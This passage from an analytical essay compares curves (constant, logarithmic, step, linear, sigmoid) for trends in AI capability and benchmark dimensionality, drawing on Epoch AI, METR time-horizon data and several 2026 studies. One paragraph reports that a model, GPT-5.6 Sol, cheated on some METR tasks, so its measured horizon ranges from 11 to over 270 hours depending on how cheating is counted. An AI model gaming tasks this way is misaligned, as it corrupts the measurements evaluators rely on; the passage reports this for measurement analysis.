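Each generation would then need the same number of models, with no model in two generations and only one from each family of near-copies. The periods should be equally long and have a similar spread of overall ability, since otherwise range restriction could produce the trend. The number of models needed depends on how fast d grows. In Wang's data from 12 benchmarks, samples of 50 models gave a 95 per cent interval for d_eff of 1.79 to 2.44, a standard error of about 0.17. With four generations of 50 models, a logarithmic curve could be told apart from a line only if b were about 2.6 or more. With eight generations, b would have to be at least about 1, a rise of two dimensions over the whole series. If b is 0.24, as in the worked fit, eight generations would need roughly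 900 models each, too many for the question to be answered in practice. Half-year periods from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026 would provide eight generations, though perhaps not 50 unrelated models in each.

Researchers need scores for individual questions because benchmark averages hide the noise. With these scores, they can split each benchmark into random halves, measure how well the halves agree, and correct the correlations between benchmarks for unreliability. They can also check whether saturated questions drive a trend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* offers a useful model for this check because its regressions let the effect of generation vary with task difficulty, which distinguishes a change limited to easy tasks from a change across all tasks.

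Each point would also have its own null, computed from simulated models that differ only in one general ability and match the real generation in cohort size, spread of ability and pass rates. This is a more demanding null than shuffled columns. The plot against g would show the observed d_eff minus the simulated d_eff. If that difference stays flat while the raw d_eff rises, changes in the cohort or in the difficulty of the tests are enough to explain the rise.

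The researchers should register their curves before the next generation exists. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for a different quantity, the effort of correcting safety failures as models grow. It counts the failures that a fixed procedure finds with a fixed budget, and states in advance what an exponent below, near or above 1 would mean. It also treats each exponent as specific to one combination of risk, method and evaluation, which would be a sensible rule for capability dimensions too. Researchers could still change the curve later, as the retrieval study did, but registration would let readers see the change.

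For the four values above, the forecasts for a fifth generation would be 1.52 from the constant, 1.71 from the logarithmic curve, 1.87 from the step and 1.88 from the line. One more generation could therefore provide evidence against the constant, but it could not distinguish a step from steady growth. By the eighth generation, the line's forecast differs from the step's by 0.45 and from the logarithmic curve's by 0.49, differences that could begin to be detectable with cohorts of 50 models.

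## How the choice of curve has fared in longer AI series

Researchers have much longer series for the level of AI ability than for its dimensionality, some with dozens of models over several years. A curve that fits one of these series is not evidence for the same curve in d_eff, because the series measure how capable models are, not in how many independent ways they differ. But they show that a longer series often doesn't settle the choice of curve, because several curves still fit about equally well and the best fit can depend on the scale or on which models are included.

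### A test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves on four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score. Another is the logarithm of the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The other two are an index of mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, where models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

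The eight candidates are a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate. The fastest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. None of the eight levels off, so a slowdown could appear only as a lower slope after the bend or for reasoning models.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error on the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data show acceleration but don't determine which curve it follows. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best,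 though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The separate lines have an advantage over the other curves because they use each model's type as well as its date. The idea for the split also came from knowing what happened in 2024. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning and computation per answer increased over the same few months, so the good fit does not show which caused the acceleration.

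A change in the tests could also have contributed. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models. An index that gives more weight to what new models do best will rise faster. Lewis considers the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

### The index since 2024

In Epoch AI's current data, the best reasoning models gain 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and a straight line through their scores explains 98 per cent of the variance.

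Even so, there may have been some acceleration that the line does not show. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at 18 points a year. Before that, it rose at 13 points a year measured from o1-mini, the first model in the series, but at only 9 measured from o1 three months later. Whether the rate grew by less than half or nearly doubled therefore depends on whether we include o1-mini, whose score has a 90 per cent interval about five points wide.

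Other evidence also points to a recent speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot use it to compare curves.

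Even in this longer series of thirteen records, how a logarithmic curve compares with a straight line depends on where the numbering starts. If we number the records 1 to 13 in order of release, the line clearly beats a + b ln(g), by 14 AIC points. But five non-reasoning models, beginning with GPT-4, had set records before o1-mini. If we start numbering at GPT-4, the same thirteen scores have numbers 6 to 18, and the line's lead shrinks to 1.4 points.

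### A turning point in task length

The sharpest disagreement about curves is over METR's time horizons. The original analysis found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to 15 record-setting models. It placed the inflection point, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025 and concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

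The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the two fits minimised different errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which counts each doubling equally. The sigmoid was fitted to the horizon itself, so the longest horizons have the most influence. On that scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 10 per cent is an error of 12 minutes, while overestimating a one-minute horizon tenfold is an error of nine minutes. The paper acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair.

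A more basic objection, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Later models soon exceeded the ceiling that the fit implied. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it must level off below about 4.6 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had added that model to its data in December 2025, but the February 2026 paper's list of models stops at GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, the date on the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The lower bound of the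 95 per cent interval, 5.3 hours, is also above the implied ceiling.

The latest data are even further from the sigmoid. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is nearly nine times the sigmoid's implied ceiling.

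The paper's two-part model of base ability and reasoning stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Its predictions were also too low, because measured horizons have since risen above the exponential. Cotra calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but allowed for faster recent growth and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By November the horizon had reached about 40 hours. An exponential predicted the horizon much better than a sigmoid, but using the old slope still produced a large error.

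These data rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but are less useful for determining the curve's exact shape. METR warns on its page that its earlier task suite gives unreliable estimates above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of that suite's 228 tasks take people that long. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and that its horizon is 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excludes those runs, and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. A curve through the last few points could bend up or down depending on how cheating is counted.

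The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although its estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The trend seems less sensitive to how human completion times are treated. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied those times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could be different.

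### Best scores on five benchmarks

Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the best scores on five benchmarks and compared the fits. The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped, but the logistic grows fastest halfway to its ceiling, while the Gompertz grows fastest at 37 per cent of the way.

| Benchmark | Points | Best curve | Second | AIC margin | Fitted ceiling |
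|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | Gompertz | 0.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | Linear | Logistic | 0.8 | none |
| MATH | 9 | Linear | Logistic | 7.5 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | Logistic | 1.1 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | Gompertz | 0.1 | 92% |

Each curve wins somewhere, but only on MATH is the margin large enough to choose by.

Different curves probably fit the five series best because benchmarks of different difficulty show different parts of one S-shape. Scores rise in a nearly straight line when models are halfway through solving a test and flatten when they have almost solved it. The series track many of the same models over the same years, so AI progress itself can't have followed a different curve in each. Each series also records the best score so far, which cannot fall, so it is smoother than the underlying results and any curve appears to fit it better.

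### Fitting earlier models and testing later ones

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Using thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models fall below at each amount of training compute. They divided the models into four release periods ending in March 2025, fitted this boundary in one period and tested it on the next.

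A curve can fit old data well just because it is flexible, so a better test is its error on models released after it was fitted. A step function, with a separate constant for each range of compute, had a calibration error of 1.7 percentage points on the models used to fit it, slightly better than the sigmoid's 1.8. On models from the following period, the step function's error rose to 2.8 points, while the sigmoid's rose only to 2.2.

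The boundary was stable for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, where the share of later models below it stayed within two points of the intended 98 per cent. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a two-point shortfall means that 4 per cent of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. On the hardest level of MATH, and to a lesser degree on IFEval, later models exceeded the boundary more often. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent over the whole data set, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15 to 52 per cent.

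The boundary relates score to compute, not to time, and each test extends only about three months ahead, within a range of compute already seen. The tests therefore show that this relation can hold from one group of models to the next, but they provide little support for long extrapolations. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released up to March 2026, and found that the old boundaries mostly held except on MATH.

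They also found that the first three principal components of the scores explained about 95 per cent of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute. More compute mainly raised models' scores on the general factor, as in the studies of model families.

The four d_eff values from Krakauer's periods are barely enough for the same kind of test. Fitted to the first three values, the constant predicts 1.40 for the fourth period, the straight line 1.42 and the logarithmic curve 1.37. The actual value was 1.87, about half a dimension above all three predictions, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of them.

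### Ability has no natural unit

Even with perfect data, the units of the vertical axis would be a problem. Lewis argues that we can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down only if each additional unit represents the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. No measure of AI ability is known to have this property. A benchmark can rank two models correctly without showing how far apart their abilities are.

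Changing the scale can therefore change the curve. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the time horizon grew from about five hours to twelve. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little more than one doubling, which is smaller than the step from one minute to five. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether this release appears to outweigh all earlier progress depends on the scale.

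Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems from the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line in the logarithm of time. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did. It showed that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

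The Epoch index has the same weakness, though it is less visible. Its numbers depend on a convention that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change the ratio between the slopes of 14 and 6, but stretching only part of it would. Record-setting non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138, and reasoning models between 137 and 162. If each point below 137 counted for 2.3, the two groups would improve at nearly the same rate. The only thing ruling out such a scale is the index's assumption that the same S-shaped curve relates ability to scores on every benchmark.

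### How far the problem extends to d_eff

d_eff is better placed than an ability score because the two ends of its scale, 1 and the number of benchmarks, have a fixed meaning, and nobody has to choose a zero or a unit. The values in between are still partly a convention. The entropy index described at the start has the same two end points but spaces the values between them differently. Suppose six benchmarks all correlate equally, and the correlation falls over four generations as follows:

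| Generation | Correlation | d_eff | Entropy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Whether the growth in dimensionality slowed depends on the index used, and neither index is wrong. Growth is exactly linear by d_eff but sub-linear by the entropy index, for which a logarithmic curve explains 99.8 per cent of the variance.

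The units of the benchmark scores also matter, because correlation measures only straight-line relations. If a single ability increases tenfold from each of five models to the next, and is recorded once in ordinary units and once as a logarithm, the two columns rank the models identically but correlate at only 0.76. This gives a d_eff of 1.27 for one ability. Researchers can avoid this by computing the correlations from ranks, which stay the same when the scale is stretched. In this example, the correlation and d_eff are then both 1.

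Using ranks does not remove d_eff's dependence on the set of benchmarks. A d_eff of 3 is half the maximum with six benchmarks but a quarter of the maximum with twelve. Two sets of equal size can also give different values for the same models, as the old and new versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard did. A curve of d_eff therefore describes growth relative to one set of benchmarks, even when every score has a sensible unit.
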